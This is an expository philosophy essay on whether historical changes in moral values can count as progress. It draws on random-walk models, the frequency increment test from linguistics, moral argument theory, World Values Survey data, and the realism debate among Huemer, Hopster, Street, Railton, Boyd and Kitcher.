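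Collecting data on more traits makes the illusion more convincing. A single trait moves toward its present level irregularly, but the average over a hundred unrelated traits stays close to the smooth line in the formula. The effect doesn't depend on using the present as the standard. If we use the values of 1900 instead, a random walk approaches them until 1900 and moves away afterwards.

Anyone who judges by present values must also expect future decline, because any change in values will move society away from the present ones. The blog post includes a joke about someone who extrapolates the chart of shrinking differences and concludes that "the future will be even less different from the present than the present".

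Most people would count the end of slavery as progress regardless of what their contemporaries thought. This is an anchor judgment, and the fact that past values grew closer to today's gives it no further support.

Now suppose that opinion also has a steady tendency to rise by $\mu$ points per survey, on top of the random steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X_T - X_t)^2\right] = (T-t)\,\sigma^2 + (T-t)^2\mu^2.$$

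If $\mu$ is 1 and the random steps are as before, acceptance 25 surveys ago was typically about 27 points from its present level instead of 10. In both processes, acceptance tends to get closer to its present level as the surveys become more recent, but the process with a direction moves much farther over long periods. Researchers can test for this difference without any view about what is better.

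### Testing for a direction

One commenter on the blog post proposed taking moral judgments that changed early in human history and counting how often they have reversed since. A random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction, even a noisy one.

Random walks reverse themselves less often than most people expect. In 101 tosses of a fair coin, the lead between heads and tails never changes about 16 percent of the time, and it changes at most twice about 45 percent of the time. So if a society turned against some practice and never turned back, that is only weak evidence that its values were moving in a direction rather than changing at random.

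The *frequency increment test* makes better use of the data because it accounts for the size of every change. Geneticists devised it to test whether a gene variant had spread through natural selection or luck. In their model of luck, each member of a new generation copies a random member of the previous one. Suppose half the adults in a village say "sneaked" and half say "snuck", and each child picks up the word from one random adult. The children might split 55 to 45 even though nobody prefers either word.

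Luck moves a share most when it is near 50 percent and least when it is near 0 or 100, and it can move it further over a longer time. The test adjusts for both by rescaling each change. If $v_i$ is the share at time $t_i$, the rescaled change is

$$Y_i = \frac{v_i - v_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,v_{i-1}(1-v_{i-1})(t_i - t_{i-1})}}.$$

If only luck is at work, these rescaled changes should average about zero. If something favors one variant, they will tend to have the same sign. With $n$ changes that have mean $\bar{Y}$ and standard deviation $s_Y$, the test calculates

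$$t = \frac{\bar{Y}}{s_Y/\sqrt{n}}$$

and rejects luck if $t$ is far enough from zero. Luck matters more in small populations, and researchers rarely know the effective size of the population that did the copying. But an unknown size stretches every $Y_i$ by the same factor, which cancels out of $t$. This is why Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, could use the test to reject luck for a population of any size.

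Geneticists call change by random copying "genetic drift". Drift in values differs because it can have a strong direction, which the test would detect.

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, applied the test to English grammar. They collected about 704,000 uses of 36 verbs with two competing past tenses from more than 100,000 American texts dated between 1810 and 2009. They rejected luck as the explanation for six of the verbs, at the usual 5 percent level. Four had moved toward an irregular form (lit, woke, snuck and dove) and two toward a regular one (weaved and smelled). They estimated that about 30 percent of findings at this level are false positives, so perhaps two of the six changed by luck.

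Chance was enough to explain the changes in most of the other verbs, including the shift from "burnt" to "burned". Newberry and colleagues showed that random copying can produce a smooth S-shaped rise once researchers average the data over long periods. Linguists had usually explained such replacements by some advantage of the winning form, and had often treated an S-shaped curve as a sign of one. Historians could likewise mistake a random rise in a moral opinion for evidence that the opinion had some advantage.

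Failing to reject luck as an explanation doesn't prove that luck was the only cause. Newberry and colleagues think that speakers probably had some preference for "knit" over "knitted", because it rhymes with other irregular verbs, but that the preference was too weak to detect among the random changes.

The results for single verbs also depend on how the data are divided into periods. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the two centuries. In most of them, between three and seven verbs showed a direction, but not always the same verbs. The change from "sneaked" to "snuck" was significant in almost every division where the periods had similar numbers of words, but in none where they were of equal length.

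Karjus and colleagues also constructed short artificial series to see where the test fails. In one, the whole series showed a clear direction, but neither half contained enough data to show it. In another, a variant rose and then fell, so each half showed a direction, but the test on the whole series suggested random change.

Moral surveys have both problems. In the General Social Survey, the share answering "always wrong" was 73 percent in 1973, 76 percent in 1990 and about 29 percent in 2022. The rescaled changes are 0.012 and −0.138, and the test gives a $p$-value of about 0.55. The test cannot rule out chance even for a fall of 47 points, because two changes in opposite directions are far too few. Including the surveys in between would help. Gallup's series rose for two decades and has since fallen, much like the artificial series that changed direction halfway.

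Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, notes that the test assumes no sampling noise. But a poll of 1,000 people typically misses the true share by about 1.5 points when opinion is evenly divided, so an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even if opinion has not changed.

*Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* (Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) offers an alternative, a neural network trained on simulated histories to distinguish chance from selection. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a method that estimates how strongly selection favored one variant and can detect when that strength changed.

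### What a direction leaves open

If a good test finds a direction in moral opinion, the cause may be that people were coming to recognize what is right. It could also be growing wealth, propaganda, or the prestige of those who held the winning view. The model that Guerrero Montero and colleagues use has a single number to cover every cause that favors one variant over another, so we cannot tell from it alone which cause was at work.

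Their work on Spanish is a good example of a direction of change that had nothing to do with truth. From word counts alone, they estimated when the spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries took effect. The new spellings spread because of the reforms, and nobody has to think they were more correct than the old ones in any deeper sense.

A random change in values can also be an improvement, even if Musschenga and Meynen would not call it progress. If a king freed his slaves on a whim and his subjects came to accept a free society as a result, many people would still say that the subjects' values had improved.

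Luck can even start a change that later spreads for other reasons. In the fifteenth century, English speakers began to replace questions like "Say they?" with "Do they say?", and Newberry and colleagues could not reject luck as the explanation. They could reject luck for the later spread of "do" to negative statements and commands, and they suggest that the chance success of "do" in questions had made it seem natural elsewhere. A moral idea might spread in a similar way, first by accident and then because it fits with what people already accept. Neither stage would show whether the idea was good.

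### What predicts the direction

Guerrero Montero and colleagues looked for causes by comparing groups of verbs. Researchers have compared moral issues in a similar way to find out why some views spread faster than others. According to Nautilus, Irina Vartanova and her colleagues studied US survey answers about 74 moral issues from 1972 to 2016. They measured how strongly the arguments for each position connect with care and fairness, compared with the arguments against it. Positions with a larger advantage on this measure gained support faster.

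Their explanation, *moral argument theory*, starts from the observation that almost everybody gives weight to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while mainly conservatives give weight to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. Supporters of gay marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents usually appeal to purity and authority. Liberals are therefore more likely to move toward acceptance than away from it. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, but as more liberals accept gay marriage, conservatives hear more arguments for it and gradually come to accept it too.

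Researchers measure a position's *argument advantage* by asking people which arguments on a list someone could use for the position and which for its opposite. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives largely agree about this, as do the young and the old (*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, 2021). Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues to test the theory's psychological premise, and the results supported it (*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, 2025).

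The theory also has a mathematical form. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of both liberals and conservatives hold the position with the advantage. In each period, a person has a probability $d$ of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If that opinion differs from their own, they switch with probability $k$, except that liberals are less likely to give up the advantaged position, and switch away from it with probability $(1-a)k$, where $a$ is the size of the advantage. The change in the share of liberals who hold the position is then

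$$\Delta p = dk\left[p(1-p) - (1-a)\,p(1-p)\right] = dk\,a\,p(1-p).$$

The share of a verb form that speakers slightly prefer also grows in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The equation applies whether a view spreads through a sound moral argument or a catchy rhyme, because it requires only that people give up one view less readily than the other.

Forecasts can also test whether opinion has a direction. If opinion followed a random walk, the best forecast would always be no change. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) compared this forecast with one that extended past trends and one that calculated each trend from the position's argument advantage. The table gives each forecast's average squared error in squared percentage points, where lower is better.

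| Forecast | From 2010 to 2018 (63 opinions) | From 2018 to 2021 (60 opinions) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.9 | 32.7 |
| Past trend continues | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Trend calculated from arguments | 19.9 | 29.7 |

Using arguments reduced the typical error for 2018 from about 6.7 to 4.5 percentage points. But the researchers already knew the 2018 answers, and they used argument scores collected well after 2010. People may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a view that has already become popular.

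The 2021 test was stricter because Strimling and colleagues fixed their method before the survey's results came out. The argument-based forecast beat the no-change forecast by a small but significant margin and got the direction right for 68 percent of the opinions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did no better overall than extending past trends. When the researchers left out 14 questions related to the George Floyd protests and the attack on the US Capitol, the figure rose to 76 percent, but they had not planned this exclusion. The survey's move to the web had also cut its response rate from 60 to 17 percent. Even so, the result is decent evidence that American moral opinion does not follow a random walk.

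*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) then looked for the same pattern in 94 societies, using surveys on 33 moral issues. Across the issues, argument advantage correlated with change in opinion at 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage and changed fastest. The odds that a respondent would call homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled per decade.

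Some of the theory's predictions also clearly failed. Arguments about fairness favor giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. The theory also predicts that people will increasingly reject parents beating their children, but acceptance rose slightly in the 35 societies with data.

The finding that opinion moves toward the side with the better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty does not by itself show moral progress. "Better" here means that respondents thought these arguments fit that side more closely, and the theory adds that such arguments persuade more people. Someone who believes that morality is mainly about harm, fairness and liberty can take the correlation as good news. But the study also found that opinion tended to move away from the side supported by arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, with a correlation of −0.65. Someone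 who gives these concerns equal weight could call the same pattern a growing blindness to half of morality.

The cause of these trends is uncertain as well. Strimling and colleagues discuss the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that prosperity makes people care less about security and more about self-expression and individual rights. They also discuss the theory that states adopt the norms of a global elite to gain legitimacy. Either process might produce some of the same trends.

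### Whose trajectory?

Societies' values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart, if some move faster than others. The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in dozens of countries since 1981, asks whether homosexuality is justifiable. On a scale from 0 for "never" to 1 for "always", the average answer rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Income per person roughly doubled in both places, from about $25,000 to $50,000, so income growth alone does not explain why acceptance rose more in Canada.

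Such widening gaps are common. Seventy-six countries took part in the survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022, and their average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 value questions that appeared in every wave. The spread between countries more than doubled on homosexuality and nearly doubled on prostitution. The gaps widened mainly because rich Western countries became more tolerant much faster than the rest of the world. Neighboring countries, however, became more alike. The set of countries changed from wave to wave, but the gaps also widened, mostly before 2010, among 33 countries with data from all three decades between 1990 and 2020.

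On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. Between Australia's first survey and the latest one, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent. In Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. If the two countries count equally, the average fell slightly, from 35.5 to 33.5 percent. But Pakistan has about nine times as many people as Australia, so if every person counts equally, the average rose from about 33 to 46 percent. The survey data don't determine which of these averages is the trajectory of human values.

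The choice of traits also matters, as it did for the invented society with two traits. In the societies that Strimling and colleagues studied, acceptance of adultery and lying fell on average, while acceptance of keeping found money rose. A value state that covers only homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage leaves these traits out and makes the world look steadily more permissive.

### A single history

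All these trajectories come from the one history that actually happened. In the comments on *Whither Moral Progress?*, one reader cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's statistics on the long decline of violence as evidence of moral progress. Another pointed out that the conclusion would have been the opposite if the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended badly, as it might well have. A third replied that we know about more near misses in recent history than in earlier centuries, so counting them would bias the trend against the present.

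We have only one history, so we cannot observe how often slavery would end or return if history were rerun many times. A long record can partly make up for this, because if the rules governing change stay the same, many steps in one history are about as informative as many short histories. Tests for direction in language change rely on this. But the rules may not stay the same for long. Printing and television each arrived once, and probably changed how moral opinions spread.

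Comparing countries also helps less than it might seem to, because countries influence one another through trade, conquest, migration and the media. Suppose that we want to estimate the average direction of change from $n$ societies, and that the random parts of any two societies' changes have a correlation of $\rho$. The number of fully independent societies that would give an equally precise estimate is

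$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between societies is 0.3, 94 societies provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones. Adding more societies of the same kind would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent societies cannot exceed $1/\rho$. The true correlation is unknown and surely varies between pairs of countries, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 94 societies equivalent to about nine independent ones.

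Strimling and colleagues randomly divided the societies they studied into two halves 300 times, and the halves always showed similar patterns of change, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. This is good evidence that the societies shared a pattern but much weaker evidence that they arrived at it separately, because a random division puts neighbors, trading partners and former colonies on both sides. Anyone who wants to treat agreement between societies as evidence of moral truth would have to rule out that they copied one another. Societies that had little outside contact would make a better comparison, but few of them left records of how their values changed before that contact.

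## Could the pattern of moral change be evidence of moral truth?

People in very different societies came to believe that the Earth is billions of years old because there is good evidence that it is. Perhaps they similarly came to condemn slavery because it is wrong and they gradually noticed. If that were the best explanation of how values have changed, nobody would have to add a linking assumption. The explanation would be an empirical hypothesis about history, which historians could compare with rival explanations.

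### The liberal trend

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) makes this argument in detail in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He is a *moral realist*, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and that people can know some of these truths. By "liberalism" he means the broad view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong.

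Huemer's evidence comes from nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonization. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery, which many societies once accepted, is illegal everywhere. He thinks beliefs changed along with practices. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable for a respected politician now.

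Huemer argues that the pattern of moral change cannot be a random walk because the changes went in one direction for centuries, affected nearly every society, and fit together. To illustrate the last point, he invents "schliberalism", an outlook on which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is fine. These views are unrelated, whereas opposition to slavery, torture and conquest follows from respect for individuals.

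The probabilities in this example are invented. If each of the nine issues had an independent 50 percent chance of moving in the liberal direction, all nine would do so in only one history out of 512. If liberalism is correct and opinion on each issue has a 90 percent chance of moving toward what is correct, all nine would do so in about 39 percent of histories. The figure is the same if growing wealth gives each issue a 90 percent chance of moving in the liberal direction, or if liberalism is wrong and opinion on each issue has a 90 percent chance of moving away from what is right. The pattern is therefore strong evidence against the 50 percent explanation, but it does not favor any one of the other three.

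The trend also depends on when we look. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) points out that Western countries have spent about fifty years giving up colonies after five hundred years of acquiring them. A character in its dialogue asks whether Huemer, had he lived in 1750, would have concluded that colonialism was an objective moral truth. Huemer could call those five centuries a long lapse, but he would first have to judge colonialism wrong.

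### Wealth, trade and imitation

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts most of the trend Huemer describes but explains it without moral truths. He first argues that the nine issues were never separate. Slavery was usually a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism encouraged each other, and American campaigns for racial and sexual equality influenced each other through their appeals to rights. Societies also influenced one another by example, negotiation and force. For instance, governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 through the United Nations rather than each arriving at it separately, and they did so soon after a war that had given many of them the same reasons to want it.

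Many societies also became richer, healthier, better educated and more industrial over the same centuries. Hopster adds that moral norms usually help people cooperate. Societies that face similar problems, such as how to trade with foreigners or organize wage labor, therefore tend to adopt similar norms whether or not moral truths exist.

Huemer had considered wealth as an explanation and rejected it, partly because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but typically not at all liberal. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests why this objection may fail. Some differences between rich and poor societies do not appear between rich and poor people within a society. For example, rich societies have far fewer children, even when their rich and poor members have about the same number. A society's wealth might therefore change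 its values even if personal wealth does not. Hanson thinks that rising wealth fits the evidence much better than slow learning of moral truth does, and that values have changed without converging. The growing gaps between countries in the World Values Survey support him on convergence, although Canada and Hong Kong show that income alone does not explain the differences.

Huemer's better objection is that each such explanation accounts for too few of the changes. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but that doesn't explain why women won the vote. Hopster responds by appealing to *consistency reasoning*, the pressure people feel to treat like cases alike. In an example he takes from the philosopher Victor Kumar, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change their mind. Once a society grants rights to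 one group, the same pressure can lead it to extend them to others.

This would explain why the changes fit together but, as Hopster acknowledges, it does not explain their direction. A society could also become consistent by taking rights away from the first group. He explains the direction by other causes, including excluded groups joining moral debate and the experience of Nazi rule.

Slavery is a useful test because people had argued against it long before they abolished it. Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once a market economy with wage labor offered a practical alternative. If people abolished slavery because they saw it was wrong, it is hard to explain why the earlier arguments failed. A realist can plausibly answer that people see a wrong more easily once they have a practical alternative, but wage labor alone explains the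 timing just as well.

Hopster concludes that historians can explain the trend without moral truths and should therefore leave them out. Some realists call this a stalemate, because whether an explanation seems complete without moral truths depends on whether one already believes in them. I think Hopster has the stronger argument if the question is only what historians need to explain the trend.

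But explaining the trend without moral truths does not show that values failed to improve. The philosopher Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), for example, accepts that there has been moral progress but denies that realism can account for it. Wealth may have made people more liberal by giving them the leisure to think clearly about how they treated others, or by sheltering them from hardships that had taught them discipline and loyalty. If wealth would have made people liberal whether or not liberal values are correct, the trend was equally likely either way and is not evidence for or against those values.

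### Is moral intuition better than chance?

Huemer also proposes a way people could gradually learn moral truths without anyone having to see the whole truth. In any period, some people are a little less biased than their contemporaries and notice some of their society's errors, but they seldom see far beyond the norms they grew up with. In 1689, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Reformers tend to argue well and often have influence as writers, professors or politicians, so opinion moves a little in their direction, and the next generation starts from there.

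A simple model isolates the assumption that this mechanism needs. Suppose each generation's reformers move opinion by $\delta$ points on a scale from illiberal to liberal, and move it toward the moral truth with probability $q$. On average, opinion then moves toward the truth by

$$q\delta - (1-q)\delta = (2q-1)\delta$$

points per generation. If $\delta$ is 5 and $q$ is 0.6, that is one point per generation. If $q$ is 0.5, there is no trend. Huemer therefore needs $q$ to be above one half, which means that the moral intuitions of people who change opinion must be better than chance.

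Like any linking assumption, this one cannot come from the record. If the truth lies at the illiberal end and $q$ is 0.4, the same liberal trend means that moral error has grown.

Huemer's explanation of abolition can be reversed in the same way. He claims that the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable, not that injustice is a force that acts on people's brains. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to see it as unjust. Since people tend to abolish what they see as seriously unjust, they would probably abolish it. But the same conclusion follows if we replace the first two premises with "moral beliefs tend to become *less* accurate" and "slavery is just". This second explanation predicts abolition as well as the first. Hardly anyone would accept it, because they already know slavery is wrong.

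Huemer supports the assumption that intuition is better than chance by appealing to a general capacity for *a priori* knowledge, which people can reach by thinking, as in mathematics. He assumes this capacity also applies to ethics. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gave a well-known argument against trusting it there. She argues that natural selection strongly influenced our basic evaluative attitudes, such as caring more about our own children than about strangers, because ancestors with these attitudes left more descendants.

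Street asks realists how natural selection was related to the moral truths they believe in. If the two were unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our attitudes to match those truths. Realists could say instead that selection favored ancestors who perceived moral truths. But a simpler explanation of why people care for their children is that children whose parents care for them are more likely to survive. This explanation works whether or not parents have a duty to care for their children.

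Huemer replies that natural selection cannot explain recent changes. Segregation laws in the United States ended in the 1960s without any genetic change that would account for it. Liberal values also conflict with attitudes that selection would favor, such as putting one's own group first. He concludes that arguments like Street's discredit the illiberal values of the past but not liberal ones.

Hopster points out that this reply only partly addresses Street's argument, because she never claimed that selection determined our particular judgments and accepts that culture and reflection also influence them. Street also argues that reflection does not avoid the problem, because we can assess one value only by relying on others that selection also influenced.

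Treating liberalism as a victory over bias also requires knowing which attitudes are biases. An attitude isn't a bias just because selection favored it, since selection probably also made people wary of heights, which are dangerous. It is a moral question whether special concern for one's own nation is a mistake or a correct judgment that selection happened to favor. A nationalist could describe the decline of this concern as the loss of an insight.

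Huemer's remaining defense is that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet people know many of them. This is a good answer to the objection that we can't know facts that have no effects, but it doesn't show that moral thinking is reliable. People can catch mathematical errors through their practical consequences, as when an engineer miscalculates and a bridge collapses. They could catch moral errors this way only if those errors had similar consequences.

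### Injustice as a source of unrest

Peter Railton argues in *Moral Realism* (1986) that some moral errors do have such consequences. He begins with a roof that collapsed under snow. We can explain the collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. This "ought" stands for an ordinary fact about how thick rafters must be to hold that much snow.

Railton proposes that moral rightness is also a kind of fact about what works, judged from everyone's point of view. An arrangement is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He calls this *social rationality*.

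When a society neglects a group's interests, the group's members are likely to become frustrated, even if they believe the society is just. They may lose morale or stop respecting authority. If they can organize, they and their allies press for change, and the resulting norms tend to give their interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

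Railton doesn't claim this produces steady progress. Repression can prevent a group from organizing, and socialization can prevent its members from wanting what would be good for them. Plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. But the theory predicts which norms should improve early. Nearly everyone can harm others by violence, theft or broken promises, so nearly everyone has a reason to support rules against them. Rules about slavery and caste should improve later, because those who benefit have much more power than those who suffer. Railton thinks history roughly fits this prediction, and that we can treat historical experience as something like experimental evidence about which practices serve people's interests.

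This mechanism needs no special faculty of moral intuition, and it makes testable predictions. But the pressure a group exerts for change depends on how well it can organize as well as on how badly society treats it. Railton notes that children and future generations cannot exert pressure for themselves. Privileged groups can also cause unrest when they expect to lose something, as the slaveholding states did when they seceded from the United States in 1860 and 1861. The mechanism therefore favors the interests of groups with organized power, which may not be the interests society has neglected.

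In *The arc of the moral universe*, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) applied a related idea to slavery, arguing that its injustice helps to explain its end. Michael Blake (2012) summarizes the reasoning in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with enslaved people's material well-being, autonomy and dignity. This conflict led them to resist, at considerable cost to their owners, and other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds. So the facts that made slavery unjust also weakened it. Philosophers call this a *moral explanation*, which *Moral Explanations* defines as one that uses moral terms to explain why something happened.

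One objection is that suffering and resistance already explain the end of slavery, so calling slavery "unjust" adds nothing to the explanation. Leiter (2009), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, contends that nobody has made the case that realists need here. Railton answers the objection by comparing injustice to valence, the capacity of atoms to combine. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of atoms, but chemists still use it to explain why compounds form. "Injustice" might similarly pick out a pattern that recurs in plantations, feudal estates and factories and has similar effects in each.

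The reply works only if injustice has fairly regular effects, and Blake doubts that it does. He considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many Americans with low incomes vote against policies that would reduce it. Knowing that an institution is unjust may therefore reveal almost nothing about how long it will last. He also questions whether slavery ended as completely as Cohen's argument requires, since many of its worst features returned under Jim Crow after federal troops left the South. Similarly, the historian Christopher Brown, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks his work on British abolition shows that moral progress is far from inevitable.

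Even if neglecting people's interests reliably produces unrest and reform, Railton and Cohen still need the premise that this neglect is what makes an arrangement wrong. Railton admits that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves. A modern follower could agree with Cohen that slavery frustrated the slaves, that they resisted, and that their resistance helped to end it, and still say that discontent had destroyed a just institution.

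### What the word "good" refers to

Railton builds his moral theory into a proposed definition of rightness. The philosopher Richard Boyd hoped to rely more on history, using it to find out what moral words already mean. Even before chemists analyzed water, the word "water" referred to H₂O, because H₂O was the main thing that led people to use the word. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd applied this idea to "good". On his account, roughly, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.

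Boyd thought that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and conditions like mutual respect that help these goods support one another. If he is right, a historian could discover what "good" refers to by studying what has guided its use, then check whether societies have come to value it more. Unlike Huemer's argument, this would also exclude the mirror criterion. If human flourishing has guided people's use of "good", the word cannot refer to human misery.

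Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested the theory in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*. It adapts Hilary Putnam's earlier thought experiment about a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which people there call "water". If a visitor from Earth says that water is H₂O and a local denies it, they are talking about different liquids, so they don't disagree.

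Now suppose that on Earth, the consequences of actions guide people's use of "right". The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, and duties that hold whatever the consequences guide their use of "right". Otherwise they use the word as we do, to decide how to act, raise their children, and praise and blame. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a promise in order to help several strangers, and a local says it would be wrong. On Boyd's theory they could both be correct, since their words refer to different properties. But they seem to disagree about what to do, unlike the two people talking about water. Horgan and Timmons concluded that what causes people to use a moral word does not settle what it refers to.

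Realists have several answers. David Copp argued in *Milk, Honey, and the Good Life on Moral Twin Earth* (2000) that "right" can be a good enough translation of the twins' word even if the two words refer to different properties. The visitor and the local could then have a real conflict over what to do without contradicting each other. A realist could also say that human needs are so similar that no human society would resemble Moral Twin Earth.

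Human societies have praised very different things. Huemer mentions that Alexander became "the Great" because of his successful campaigns of violence. If success in war had guided a society's use of "good" for a thousand years, its historians could follow Boyd's method, conclude that "good" refers to military success, and count each increase in enthusiasm for conquest as moral progress. They would be right in their sense of the word. We would still have to decide whether to value what their word refers to or what ours does, and preferring ours is a normative assumption. Boyd's theory rules out the mirror criterion for speakers of a given language, but it cannot show that their word "good" refers to something worth caring about.

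### Can one explanation still be better?

The realist's strongest remaining point is that two explanations can fit the same facts but differ in how well they fit our other beliefs. Huemer holds that a single capacity leads people toward the truth in both mathematics and ethics. If the reversed account were right, the same capacity would lead them toward the truth in mathematics but away from it in ethics, and that difference would need explaining.

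A critic of liberalism could argue that people often gain from a false moral belief but rarely from a false theorem, and that clever people are good at finding arguments for what suits them. If Huemer is right that reformers tend to be writers, professors and politicians, the views that spread may be the ones that suit these groups.

But if moral intuition is worse than chance, the critic should not trust their own intuition that liberalism is wrong. They could rely on scripture or tradition instead, but then they need a reason to trust those. The reversed account could still be true, but it is hard for anyone to believe on the basis of their own moral judgment, and that seems a fair reason to give it a lower prior probability.

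With such a prior, the historical record becomes evidence. Suppose someone starts 70 percent confident that liberal values are right and, independently, 80 percent confident that moral intuition is better than chance. Suppose also that a long liberal trend leaves only two possibilities. Either liberal values are right and intuition is better than chance, or liberal values are wrong and intuition is worse than chance. Their prior probabilities were $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. Rescaled so that the two sum to 1, the first has a probability of $0.56/0.62$, or about 90 percent.

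A traditionalist might share the 80 percent confidence in intuition but give liberal values only a 20 percent chance of being right. The two possibilities start out equally likely, at 16 percent each. The same trend raises the traditionalist's confidence in liberal values from 20 to 50 percent but lowers their confidence in moral intuition from 80 to 50 percent. If someone starts at 50 percent on both questions, the trend doesn't change either estimate.

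Hopster's common causes weaken the evidence but don't remove it. Suppose the first person also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that wealth and imitation would have produced the liberal trend whatever the moral truth was. The trend then raises their confidence in liberal values from 70 to about 78 percent, rather than to 90 percent.

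## Can progress be judged by how values change instead of where they end up?

Suppose that in two countries the share of people who condemn divorce falls from 60 to 30 percent in twenty years. In one country, people argue about divorce in newspapers and at family dinners, and many change their minds. In the other, the government jails clergy who preach against divorce and rewrites the schoolbooks. Values follow the same trajectory in both countries, but plenty of people would call the first change progress and the second indoctrination, whatever they think of divorce.

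Some philosophers build on this reaction by arguing that a change counts as progress because of the process that produced it, so nobody has to rank value states. Some AI researchers similarly ask whether a change in a person's preferences was "legitimate". If this approach works, it avoids the fitting result, which is about rankings of value states.

Judging progress by how values change also means that a return to an earlier value state no longer rules out unbroken progress, since people may have reasoned well both when they left it and when they returned. Without a record of how the changes came about, a series of value states is consistent with every possible set of verdicts about which changes were progress.

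### What makes a process a good one

The philosopher Philip Kitcher regards morality as a "social technology" that our ancestors invented because their sympathy for one another was limited. He thinks societies make progress when they change their moral practices to overcome their problems. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that he rejects the idea that progress consists in discovering moral truths that exist independently of human minds.

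But slaveholders whose workers keep escaping have a problem too. Kitcher responds by calling for a conversation that includes everyone the problem affects. The participants should be well informed and willing to take up one another's perspectives. They should also aim for an outcome all of them can tolerate, according to the bookseller Akademika's description of his book *Moral Progress*.

Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, is more concerned with power. She argues that people who profit from an injustice tend to misjudge its victims' abilities and situation. John Newton, an English slave-ship captain and devout Christian, had no scruples about his trade. According to University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which discusses one of Anderson's lectures, he came to look back on it with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. In *The Quest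 for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that societies can improve their moral principles by testing them in "experiments in living". They are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected can help design the experiments and interpret the results.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give an example of such bias in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). In a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quoted, a French aristocrat writes to her daughter as a fond grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She calls this a fine example that should teach people not to throw stones in their governors' gardens.

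Buchanan and Powell judge progress only partly by how values change. They also count better compliance with valid moral norms as progress, but they treat our current beliefs about which norms are valid as provisional because earlier generations were so often wrong. For a change to be progress in the strong sense, people must have improved or exercised their moral capacities, so a change that comes about by luck doesn't qualify even if it leaves things better. They also consider judgments about progress more reliable when the people making them have good information, hear excluded points of view and take precautions against known biases.

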